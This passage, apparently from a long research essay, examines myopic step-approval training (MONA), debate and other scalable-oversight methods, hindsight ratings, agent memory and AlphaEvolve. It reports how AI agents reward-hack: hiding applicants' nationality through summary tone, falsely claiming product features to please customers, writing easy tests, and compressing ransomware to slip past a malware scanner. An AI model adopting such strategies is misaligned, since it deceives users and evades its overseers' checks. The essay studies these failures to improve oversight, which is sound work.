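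Experiments with debate have mostly used questions that existing evidence could settle, but when a rater scores a step, the evidence that would settle the argument doesn't exist yet. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could quote from them. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent when the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people assessed contested claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one, but there too the facts already existed.

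### Playing chess on advice from liars

A small experiment in 2023 did require judgements about the future. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player chose moves with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The organiser, who writes as Zane, was the honest adviser in the first game. The weak player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the strongest adviser up to about 1,600. Their opponent was a chess program rated perhaps 1,200 to 1,300.

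Alex won, and he could tell he was playing better than usual. He found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of moves himself, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that evaluation is easier than generation. But he ended the game 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

Two moments show how a rater might go wrong. At move 21, Zane honestly recommended an active queen move. One of the liars also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. The computer later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex. Near the end, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but the sacrifice looked suspicious to everyone and Alex refused. He knew that some of his advisers were lying, so he avoided anything that looked risky.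 A rater with good reason to distrust the helpers may likewise reject the surprising steps that they were supposed to help the rater approve.

In a second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1,900, and he lost. He was sure that one adviser was lying, but when time was short he followed that adviser's suggestion and captured a rook, which left his queen undefended. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder. Because the gap in skill was so large, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead and had to argue from general principles, which the liars could use just as well.

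The two informal games are weak evidence, partly because the liars in the first mostly gave good advice while waiting for a chance to mislead that never came. But a larger 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues found the same trend. They measured how well weaker language models supervised stronger ones in four games, including debate and finding hidden backdoors in code. They then modelled chains of supervision in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, much as in iterated amplification. For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was about 52% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other games. These games test whether an overseer can catch an opponent trying to deceive it. An honest agent would be easier to supervise, though its rater might still misjudge a good plan.

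Training on approval can teach an agent to be persuasive. If the rater reads the agent's explanation, a more convincing explanation raises the score even when the action is no better. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and found that time-pressed evaluators then accepted wrong answers much more often, although the models were no better at the tasks. A developer can hide the explanations from the rater, but then the rater loses help that might have led them to approve Move 37.

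Christiano replies that critics could answer the agent, and that each new system could face reviewers who have already dealt with many slightly weaker ones. He thought this might handle deception that a good rebuttal can expose, but it would not handle an argument that frightens the rater, or an output that takes over the rater's computer before any critic can respond. He also once suggested passing every output through a weaker model first, but dropped the idea because a strong model might learn to communicate through the filter. Short steps give the rater some protection, because an agent that talks the rater into one bad step has to persuade them again at the next.

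### Do models have better foresight than experts?

If AI models could already predict the value of a step better than people can, a developer might need much less of this support for raters. Some recent evidence points that way. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts on a set of AI research tasks, meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to do as well as the best expert attempts. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours on one chip. The model's score covers seven of the eight tasks because it refused one. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end favours the model, which also cost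 about a thirtieth as much per run.

Such a model would probably make a useful rater of experiments. But it saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so its lead may come largely from learning quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight more directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. Assuming that each score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. They predict much better than the naive guess, but a model used as a rater would still make errors well above the noise, even when predicting only one experiment ahead.

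The winning experiments were also fairly conventional. A model classified 540 submissions by novelty and found many that combined or adapted known techniques, but none with a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either. TasteVal therefore gives little indication of how a model would rate a step as unfamiliar as Move 37.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two directions for a project without seeing how either turned out. It used 502 points in software and machine-learning projects where an agent could have taken either direction and the records showed which was better. Models saw only the work up to that point. They had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

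Fourteen models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when the deciding evidence would appear only after more work. After two human reviewers read summaries of the outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear verdicts on the better direction matched the recorded answer. Pan and colleagues removed questions that were too easy, so the benchmark overstates how often models choose badly in ordinary work. But it suggests that current models' foresight is weakest when the deciding evidence has yet to appear, which is when a rater would most need it.

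Letting a model think for longer is the simplest way to make a rater stronger than an agent that uses the same model, so the effect of longer thinking also bears on Shah's argument. When Pan and colleagues raised two models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, accuracy changed by −0.2 and +2.2 points. The models already thought longest about the questions they did worst on. In TasteVal, however, more thinking made Claude Opus 5.0 more efficient, perhaps because it had fresh results to think about. Longer thought can extract more from the evidence a rater has, but some forks depend on evidence that nobody has yet. Neither experiment tried decomposition or debate, which might do better than one model thinking alone.

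In the fields where Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted help, outcomes are rarely available even afterwards. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the model's score could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

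The researchers themselves matched each other's preferences only 53% of the time before discussion. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only verdicts they felt strongly about. The 77% comes from pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. Discussion evidently removed some misreadings and hasty judgements. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether discussion made the ratings more accurate. Pan and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of ideas often flipped once they had tried them.

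### Foresight learned from other people's outcomes

So far, the clearest way to improve raters' forecasts is to show them outcomes. Pan and colleagues told a copy of a model which direction had turned out better and had it explain the choice. They then trained the same model to reproduce that reasoning without being told the outcome. Its score on unseen software tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised another agent, that agent's success rate on 41 tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, although the researchers had used earlier attempts to find the points where advice would matter.

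A helper trained on past outcomes brings them into the reward indirectly, but this is less of a safety problem than rewarding the agent for its own outcomes. MONA requires only that a step's score not depend on what happened after the agent took that step. The agent can't tamper with results recorded before its training began, so a rater who learned from them gives it no new reason to set up a multi-step reward hack. This argument would not apply to a helper that keeps learning from the agent's own results.

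The objection is much harder to answer as a point about capability. A helper trained on past projects will forecast best for steps similar to ones people or agents have already tried. A helper trained on old Go games would have rated the early 3-3 invasion poorly, as the textbooks did, and ten more copies of the helper would have given it the same rating.

### Why train on ratings at all?

If a person with helpers can work out the best step, they could write it down and train the agent to copy it. These demonstrations are simpler than ratings, and they don't reward the agent for finding actions the rater overrates. A developer could also skip the training and let the helpers choose the actions.

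A rater who takes an hour over each step is too slow to run a business, which is one reason to train an agent instead. But that doesn't explain why ratings should be better than demonstrations. Part of the explanation is that ratings also show how bad the alternatives are, which helped the chess agent trained by Ruoss and colleagues. A rater can also take into account that the agent is less skilled than the expert, as with the driver on the narrow road.

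The most important reason is that raters can approve steps that they would not have found. Alex improved his chess this way, and several grandmasters approved of AlphaZero's ideas once they saw its calculations. Shah's argument doesn't depend on this, because his rater would have found the step eventually. But a rater who can only recognise good steps is much easier to build than one who can produce them all. With such a rater, the agent has to search where the rater has not looked, and training rewards it for finding errors in the rater's judgement as well as good steps that the rater missed. A developer who wants the agent to do more than repeat the rater's own choices faster has to accept that it will find some of these errors too.

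## How much of the outcome can a rater see before approval becomes outcome reward?

Raters would make fewer errors if they could see where a step led before scoring it. But a rater who sees everything that follows is in effect giving outcome reward, so the agent again gains by influencing later results. Farquhar and colleagues order their six ways of scoring from pure forecasting to watching the real episode, and they expect each to let the agent learn more strategies than the one before but give less protection.

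Their loan task, in which the agent gains by hiding a hint about the applicant's nationality in its summary, helps to compare the six ways of scoring. The table shows which of them would reward such a hint, and how each would score the sacrifice in the tree if the agent already knows the follow-up.

| How the rater arrives at a score | Score for the sacrifice | Does a hidden hint raise the summary's score? |
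|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | 1 | No, the rater would decide without it |
| Judges how useful the step is if the agent carries on | 1, or 10 if the rater sees the follow-up | Only if the rater sees what the hint is for and approves |
| Asks a better forecaster | 10 if the forecaster sees the follow-up | Yes, if the forecaster notices it |
| Finishes the task, really or in a simulator | 1, because the rater retreats | Yes, if it sways the rater |
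| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 10 | Yes |
| Watches the real episode | 10 | Yes |

In the second method, the rater judges how useful the step is if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used such ratings in their main experiments.

A better forecaster could be a research team or a prediction market, where traders earn money by forecasting correctly. The rater might ask traders to predict the agent's final score and use the market price as the approval. The agent could then learn strategies that the rater could never have judged alone. But traders earn nothing by pointing out that the agent will get its score improperly. A trader who noticed the hint in a loan summary would bet on a high score, and the rater would see a high price without knowing the reason. The MONA researchers now take a stricter position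 than before, that a rater who uses a highly accurate predictor to see the future, and then rates that future, brings back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

Theorem C.3 implies that accurate forecasts don't prevent reward hacking, because an agent that learns from perfect forecasts of a reward behaves optimally for that reward, even if it is the wrong one. In the camera game, the approval scores were forecasts of the correct reward. If they had been perfect forecasts of the measured reward, the myopic agent would have learned to block the camera, even if nobody had ever watched it do so. Hiding the outcome from the rater therefore helps only if the rater's forecast doesn't already give credit for the hack.

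In the remaining three methods, the rater uses consequences instead of forecasts. If the rater finishes the task, the agent gains nothing from a hack that the rater would almost never complete, but it can gain from one that the rater might complete without noticing, and from nudging the rater toward completing it. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, its incentives are nearly those of ordinary training, except where the simulator lacks features of the real world. For example, in a simulated camera game where boxes didn't block the view, the agent would gain nothing by pushing one in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a developer with such a simulator could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in it. If the rater watches the real episode and repeats the calculations of ordinary training, MONA has no benefit.

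This ordering still rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* includes software for exact, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned approval, but leaves both kinds of simulated continuation to later work.

### A frozen model finishes the episode

Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated continuation in the loan task while keeping optimisation myopic. They passed each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, instead of having a language model rate it. The frozen model accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary.

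Agents quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone, even though the frozen model never learns and so can't develop a private code with an agent. Changing only the nationality in the applications changed the decisions, which confirmed this.

The difference in tone can be slight. An agent under ordinary training wrote a pair of summaries about an applicant, a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it described her as English, the agent wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income" and needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentioned nationality.

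The unwanted strategy returned because the developer had put the decision's reward into the summary's score, even though training passed nothing back from the decision itself. A decision-maker that uses only cash flow earns an average of 0.4. Suppose a summary's warm or cool tone leads the frozen model to accept 80% of the Welsh applicants and reject 80% of the English ones. The model is then right 80% of the time and earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so those summaries score higher.

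Freezing the model limits what the agent can learn, because only signals that the model already responds to will earn reward. Agents under ordinary training had no such limit. Early on, their summaries worked almost as well on an untrained copy of the model as on the agents themselves, so the agents were mainly exploiting habits that the copy shared. By the end of training, the copy earned only about half as much reward as the agents from the same summaries, because the agents had learned to read hints that the copy missed.

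Letting a model finish the episode is not always harmful. Math-Shepherd also scored steps by how later attempts turned out, but it checked the answers against an answer key, so a change of tone could not make a wrong answer count as correct. In the loan task, by contrast, the decision that counted as "right" was the biased one.

### Waiting for the reply

A rater can see an action's consequences without a simulator by waiting for them. In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated with Rohin Shah whether raters should wait. Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. With step approval, the rater has to judge immediately whether the email was good. With ordinary training, the rater can score the email 0 and reward the agent later, when a reply shows how good it was. The training procedure then passes that reward back to the email. Ngo thought giving this up would be a serious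 handicap. The same problem arises when a rater has to judge a speech from the draft instead of the audience's reaction, or a startup idea before anyone has tried it.

Shah answered that the rater could let the whole episode finish and then score each action separately. This wouldn't slow training much, because most reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until an episode ends anyway. Ngo called this semi-myopia, because each action is still reinforced only by its own score, but that score reflects what happened afterward.

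He accepted that semi-myopia would remove part of the handicap, but objected that it would also remove the protection, because the rater would do the same credit assignment as outcome training. Suppose the reply to the email is worth 10. Outcome training scores the email 0 and the reply 10, then credits the email with the later 10. A rater who has read the reply gives the email 10 directly. If the agent got the reply by making a false promise, both methods reinforce it equally. If a long series of actions misleads the rater into admiring the final result, the rater will look back and approve every action in the series.

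An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows the risk of waiting to see an action's outcome before rating it. An agent learning to make money with a computer starts sending ransomware. The developer scans outgoing code for malware, but the agent can get past the scanner by compressing the code. A rater who rates the compression beforehand sees no benefit in it, so the agent has no reason to learn it, even if the rater never thought of this trick. A rater who waits sees a clean scan followed by a payment, and may well approve of the compression.

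Shah agreed that if manipulation might take a certain number of actions, the rater should not wait that long before judging. But he noted that many reward hacks are cruder. In a boat-racing game, an agent meant to finish the race went round in circles to collect points. Anyone would have disapproved of this, whether they judged it before or after it happened. Waiting does little harm when the rater can easily recognise a bad strategy.

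Ngo also doubted that refusing to wait for outcomes would give much protection, because a detailed forecast can mislead the rater as much as the outcome itself. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the rater has to predict the rest of the book, and may be won over by the predicted propaganda. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but Ngo thought it would be too vague for difficult work. For example, someone supervising the building of a rocket may have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

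The ratings of the summaries had so little effect on the agent that the main loan experiment doesn't show whether a rater could forecast well enough to guide the agent and still be hard to manipulate.

### Advice that pleases the customer

Raters who forecast consequences can also do serious damage, and hindsight can repair it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight of its features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot for this information.

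The researchers scored each customer's actual benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and gets a benefit of 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a benefit of 1 but gets −1. A customer who rates the conversation immediately will prefer the lie, by 1 to 0, while one who first finds out what the television is like will prefer the truth, by 0 to −1.

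A large language model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, 10,000 of which served as training data. In one version it gave its ratings at the end of the conversation, and in the other it was first told how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second version hindsight simulation, because no real purchase is made. The table shows the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on these ratings.

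| When the simulated customer rated the advice | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Real benefit, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a purchase simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a purchase simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. After training with hindsight, it told customers when nothing in the shop met their requirement. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other simulated settings, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

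They also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose from a few set questions and read answers that the chatbots had written in advance. Right after the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second, and the average benefit was −0.16 and 0.43, respectively. The effect is large, and it doesn't depend on a language model simulating the customer.

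The table's last row shows that the simulated purchases didn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that the model can predict what a product is like without reading the chatbot's claims about it. The prediction may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favor. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to rely on beliefs that the chatbot has just shaped.

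### Errors within a step and strategies across steps

In the shop, the chatbot had finished its work by the time the customer rated it, and nothing it had said could change whether the television had 8K resolution. With hindsight, the customer learned the resolution, which corrected an error in rating a single step. In the loan task, the summary got its score by influencing the next decision, and the measure of success was biased, so hindsight rewarded a strategy that spanned two steps.

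Farquhar and colleagues describe flattering advice of this kind as single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would keep the rater's foresight and address the flattery by helping raters judge better. This would be easy in the shop, where a rater who could look up the product's features would have caught the false claim without waiting for a purchase. The experiment by Liang and colleagues is strong evidence against forecasts by uninformed raters, but weaker evidence against forecasts in general. It is stronger evidence where the rater has nothing to look up, such as when a chatbot advises someone to change careers.

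The benefit of hindsight could also disappear if the chatbot had more to do. Suppose it also handled complaints, and raters scored its advice by whether the customer had complained within 30 days. It could then earn high scores by recommending unsuitable products and making complaints tedious to file, or by recommending products that tend to break after the 30 days are up. Scoring the recommendation before the sale would give it no reason to do either. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages.

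Heath describes a similar choice for AI systems that run scientific experiments. A rater who scores experiments by whether the results were statistically significant will encourage the system to try one analysis after another until something looks significant. But if the rater scores only whether the system followed a plan registered in advance, the system may be too restricted to discover anything.

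A developer could look for consequences that the agent can't distort. For an experiment, this might be a replication by a separate laboratory that receives the method but not the agent's argument for it. In the shop, the product's true features served this purpose. Such a check would correct the rater's mistakes about a step without rewarding the agent for rigging later measurements. But the check has to measure what the developer wants. In the loan task, an independent check against the biased labels would still have rewarded the use of nationality. In many long tasks, the agent also affects almost everything a rater might later look at.

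### How long is a step?

The distinction between errors within a step and strategies across steps depends on how the developer divides the task into steps. Many tasks have a natural unit, but the developer doesn't have to use it, and MONA gives no protection within a step.

If Farquhar and colleagues had treated writing the tests and writing the program as a single step in their coding task, that step's score would have included the reward for passing the tests, and the agent would have been rewarded for writing easy ones. When a step covers the whole project, the rater has nothing left to forecast. The approval term in the MONA objective is then zero and the immediate reward is the total reward, so approval and outcome reward are the same.

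Shorter steps don't remove every hack. In a single step, the agent could still write a program that looks up each test's input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues think hacks like this are usually easier to detect. They advise keeping each step safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one go. Nobody knows how long such a step could be for a very capable agent, but it might be very short.

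The boundary is less clear when rewards flow back over only a few steps. Suppose training credits each step with its own reward and the next step's. The third step's reward then has no direct effect on what the agent learns to do at the first step. But it does affect the second step, where the agent may learn to act in ways that serve that reward, and the agent learns to act at the first step in ways that fit this later behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than full optimisation over the episode, but hard to predict.

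In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes ends a step only when the AI contacts the outside world, so hours of isolated thinking, perhaps with a saved copy of the internet, count as one step. Within the step, training works like outcome reward, where the outcome is the auditors' verdict on the proposal.

Five hours of closed-off thinking are much safer than five hours of action, because the agent can't act on the outside world to raise its score later. But Byrnes points out that training will still favour whatever thinking leads to a better verdict. This includes planning ahead, inventing methods that no human would use, and working out how the auditors will react to different proposals. The auditors judge the final proposal and may see none of the thinking behind it.

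They may also lack the knowledge that the agent has built up over many earlier steps. Byrnes imagines an agent that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to reward it properly, the auditors have to distinguish it from a thousand or a million similar proposals that wouldn't advance the project. Byrnes thinks this could take them nearly as much work as redoing the design up to that point. Under MONA, they can study everything that happened before the proposal, because earlier steps earn nothing from a later score, but they can't wait for the supplier's answer, which might show in one line whether the question was worth asking.

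## Can observations during a task do the work of outcome reward?

The supplier's answer arrives too late for the auditors to use in scoring the question, but the agent can use it to choose its next step. Agents trained on step approval respond to real results in this way throughout a task, even though no result changes the score of the action that produced it.

A result the agent observes during a task can change what it does next without changing its policy, just as a driver who brakes at a red light is following a rule they already know. Outcome reward changes the policy itself, so the agent acts differently the next time it is in the same situation.

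### A wrong click

Rohin Shah gave the example of an agent that books a table on a restaurant's website. An inattentive rater approves an unhelpful click on "Menu". Once the agent is looking at the menu, the rater should approve going back and then clicking "Book". Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

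Suppose a booking takes ten correct clicks, and the agent chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If it can undo each mistake with one more click, it needs about 12 clicks on average. If any mistake ended the task, the agent would succeed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The agent and the rater both need to remember what has happened. If the rater scored only the page on the screen, "Menu" would get the highest score again as soon as the agent went back, and the agent could repeat this loop forever. Shah pointed out that the rater sees the history and so shouldn't repeat the mistake immediately.

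In the next booking, though, the agent may well click "Menu" again, because that click got a high score. Shah suggested letting the rater see the immediate result of each action before scoring it. The rater would then see that the click had led to a menu and give it a low score, and training would make the click less likely. He thought this was mostly safe. The agent could gain by making the next screen look good, but not by influencing anything after that.

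How much this helps depends on what the next screen shows. After the agent sends an email, the screen may show only that the email was sent. Shah also recommended longer steps, of perhaps 100 clicks each, for an agent that could otherwise do little more than press a button in each step. The rater can learn more from the result of a longer step, but the agent also has more room to shape that result.

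### Approving a test

Observation is more powerful when the agent deliberately seeks information. Suppose option A pays 5, and option B pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. Without more information, each is worth 5 on average. A test that costs 1 reveals what B pays. If the agent runs it, half the time it learns that B pays 10 and takes B, and half the time it takes A, for an average of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5.

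The rater therefore gives the test a score of 6.5, compared with 5 for choosing either option immediately. After seeing the result, the rater scores the options again, and the agent takes the better one. Neither the rater nor the agent knew which option that would be when the rater approved the test.

The rater does have to foresee that the result could change the decision. If the agent would take A whatever the test showed, running the test would waste 1. But the forecast can be rough. If *p* is the chance that B yields 10, the test is worth 4 + 5*p*, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10*p*, so the test scores highest whenever *p* is between 20% and 80%. The test can also be unreliable. With even odds on B, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 5.5, and any test that is right more than 70% of the time is worth running.

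Much practical work is like this example. A rater can approve running a program's tests without knowing where the bug is, or approve asking a customer a question without knowing the answer. An agent trained on step approval can therefore finish a task using information its rater lacked at the start, so the approval ceiling can be well above what the rater could have planned in advance.

Under MONA, the agent also has no reason to favor a test that is likely to give a favorable result, because the result doesn't affect the score for choosing that test. The agent could still gain by proposing a worthless test that looks informative.

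The same reasoning can help with the sacrifice. Suppose the agent can try it in a practice game first, which lowers the value of the final result by 1. A rater who is certain that the sacrifice is worth 1 will rate the practice game 4, because the agent would lose 1 and then play the quiet move anyway. A rater who sees more than a 20% chance that practice will reveal a line worth 10 will prefer the practice game to the quiet move, even without seeing the follow-up. But the agent still has to find the follow-up during practice, and many tasks, such as founding a company, can't be practiced with little time or money.

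### Agents that don't look

A language model may not check its results even when checking is easy. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models simulated calendar, task and mail services. After each agent had completed a task successfully, the researchers changed one detail of the service without announcing it. For example, they renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests in the old form but stored the event without participants. The agent could discover this by reading the event back.

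| What the agent had | Success after the change | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation | 46% | |
| Complete documentation and an instruction to check the result | 91% | 6.5 |
| Incomplete documentation | 23% | |
| Incomplete documentation and an instruction to check the result | 69% | 10.6 |

The models' weights stayed fixed, so the gains came entirely from what the agents saw and did during the task. Agents whose experience was still valid needed only about 3 calls. The services were small and the errors were easy to fix, so the gains would probably be smaller in most real work.

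Seeing a result isn't always enough for an agent to correct its mistake. When the service automatically returned the stored event or task after every change, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and made no further attempt to correct it. A rater could easily teach an agent to check results by approving the steps where it does so, since checking is a good idea whatever it reveals.

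### Results that come too late

The agent can observe the results of an opening step only after taking it, so the cautious rater's agent still plays quiet. Shah's suggestion wouldn't help with Move 37 either, because the move's only immediate result was one more stone on the board.

Observing the result also can't undo a payment to a fraudster or recall a confidential email. For such actions, the rater's forecast has to be right the first time, unless the agent can try something reversible first, such as showing someone a draft. Raters therefore have a reason to approve tests before irreversible steps, even when the tests are slow or expensive.

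What an agent learns by observation is normally lost when the episode ends. Silver and Sutton note that language-model systems have typically carried little or no information from one episode to the next. Suppose the agent faces the same options A and B in 100 episodes, and B always gives the same reward. An agent that forgets has to run the test every time and averages 6.5 per episode, while one that remembers runs it only once and averages almost 7.5.

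### Keeping notes

Developers increasingly give agents a memory that lasts between episodes, usually a set of searchable notes, without changing the model's weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* calls such an agent a "frozen novice" because the whole system may improve a great deal, but without the right note the model is as unskilled as before.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an agent's own notes can help it. Their agents made four attempts at each of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, and after every attempt they wrote down a rule for next time. In one version they learned only whether they had succeeded, and in another they also received the correct actions after a failure. Compared with an agent without memory, agents using Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often in the first version and 2.6 times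 as often in the second. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These gains are substantial, but the tasks were repeated, so an agent given corrections had already received the answer to any task it had failed. Even so, the Mistral agent solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) found gains of 24.0% and 29.4% over five rounds for two models used as agents that operate graphical interfaces, again without retraining them.

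In Tablan and colleagues' version without corrections, the agent's notes depended on whether the task had succeeded, so they contained outcome information that can affect the agent's first step in the next episode. In the tree, an agent that once found the winning line by chance could write down "sacrifice, then follow-up: 10". It might then play the sacrifice because of the note, or show the note to the rater, who might raise the score.

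Notes can bring back reward hacking in the same way. In the loan task, an agent could record that favourable summaries of Welsh applicants tended to earn points, and keep writing them without any change to its weights. If the developer keeps whichever notes lead to high scores, the hack will survive even though myopic training never rewarded it. A developer who wants MONA's protection therefore has to control what agents learn from their notes as well as from training. For example, the developer could keep a note that the "Menu" link doesn't lead to the booking form, which seems harmless, but remove one that says a certain tone earns points.

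Notes can also discourage agents from looking for new information. Xu and colleagues found that when the documentation was incomplete, valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%, but outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Agents with either kind of experience rarely searched the documentation before acting. When the documentation was complete, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. A lesson kept after an episode can therefore be worse than no lesson if the agent relies on it instead of checking the current situation.

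### Keeping the best attempt

A developer can also use outcomes without any learning, by having the agent try many times and keeping the attempt with the best outcome. Suppose an agent trained on the cautious rater's scores still plays the sacrifice 1% of the time, and always plays the follow-up after it. In 500 games, it has a 99% chance of playing the winning line at least once. If it does, the developer can keep that game, even though the rater disapproved of the line's first move.

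Repetition alone may help much less on real tasks. *Hippo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without memory on four test websites, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 64.3% chance of success, the agent would have solved nearly all the tasks within eight attempts. It must have been failing the same tasks repeatedly.

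Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, builds on its earlier attempts instead. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that begins with a simple program and a way to score it automatically. The system picks earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model proposes a change, and the system runs the new program, scores it, and adds the program and its score to the database. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, so a promising approach can stay in it without scoring best at first.

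The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. When the researchers always gave the model the original program instead of letting it build on earlier successes, the results were significantly worse.

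AlphaEvolve selected programs by their measured results, and no rater had to foresee which changes would lead to these discoveries. This shows only that an agent can benefit from outcomes without updating a model's weights, not that agents can do without outcomes. It fits Silver and Sutton's broad definition of reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error to achieve a goal, whether the agent updates its weights or adapts to feedback in its context.

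People still need foresight to design the measurement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, mention several typos in the scoring code for one of AlphaEvolve's problems, so the code posed a different problem from the intended one. Selection favours whatever scores well under such a mistake, just as training would.

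AlphaEvolve has a safety advantage over an agent that acts directly in the world, because people can inspect its programs before using them. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines over one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could understand and debug it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Developers could test candidate rules on a simulator, whereas an agent negotiating with a customer can't try a thousand approaches and keep the best one.

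### What changing the weights adds

Wang and colleagues compared selection alone with selection plus reinforcement learning, using a similar system and two small open models. Training the model on its own attempts gave consistently better results on four mathematical problems. The trained model also made faster progress on problems it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than a list of good programs. But selection by measured results can evidently achieve a lot by itself, because on one problem, packing circles into a square, an 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's result without this extra training.

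Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a larger open model on one problem at a time. Each problem took 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. On one task, writing fast code for a graphics chip, the model's code ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

Their system uses a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's to choose which earlier solution to build on, but it values each solution by the best result that has come from it instead of the average. In the tree, one follow-up and one retreat would give the position after the sacrifice a value of 10 instead of 5.5. A solution that looks poor at first can therefore earn credit once the system has built something good from it. This part of the method requires no change to the model's weights.

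## Do superhuman plans require reward from realised outcomes?

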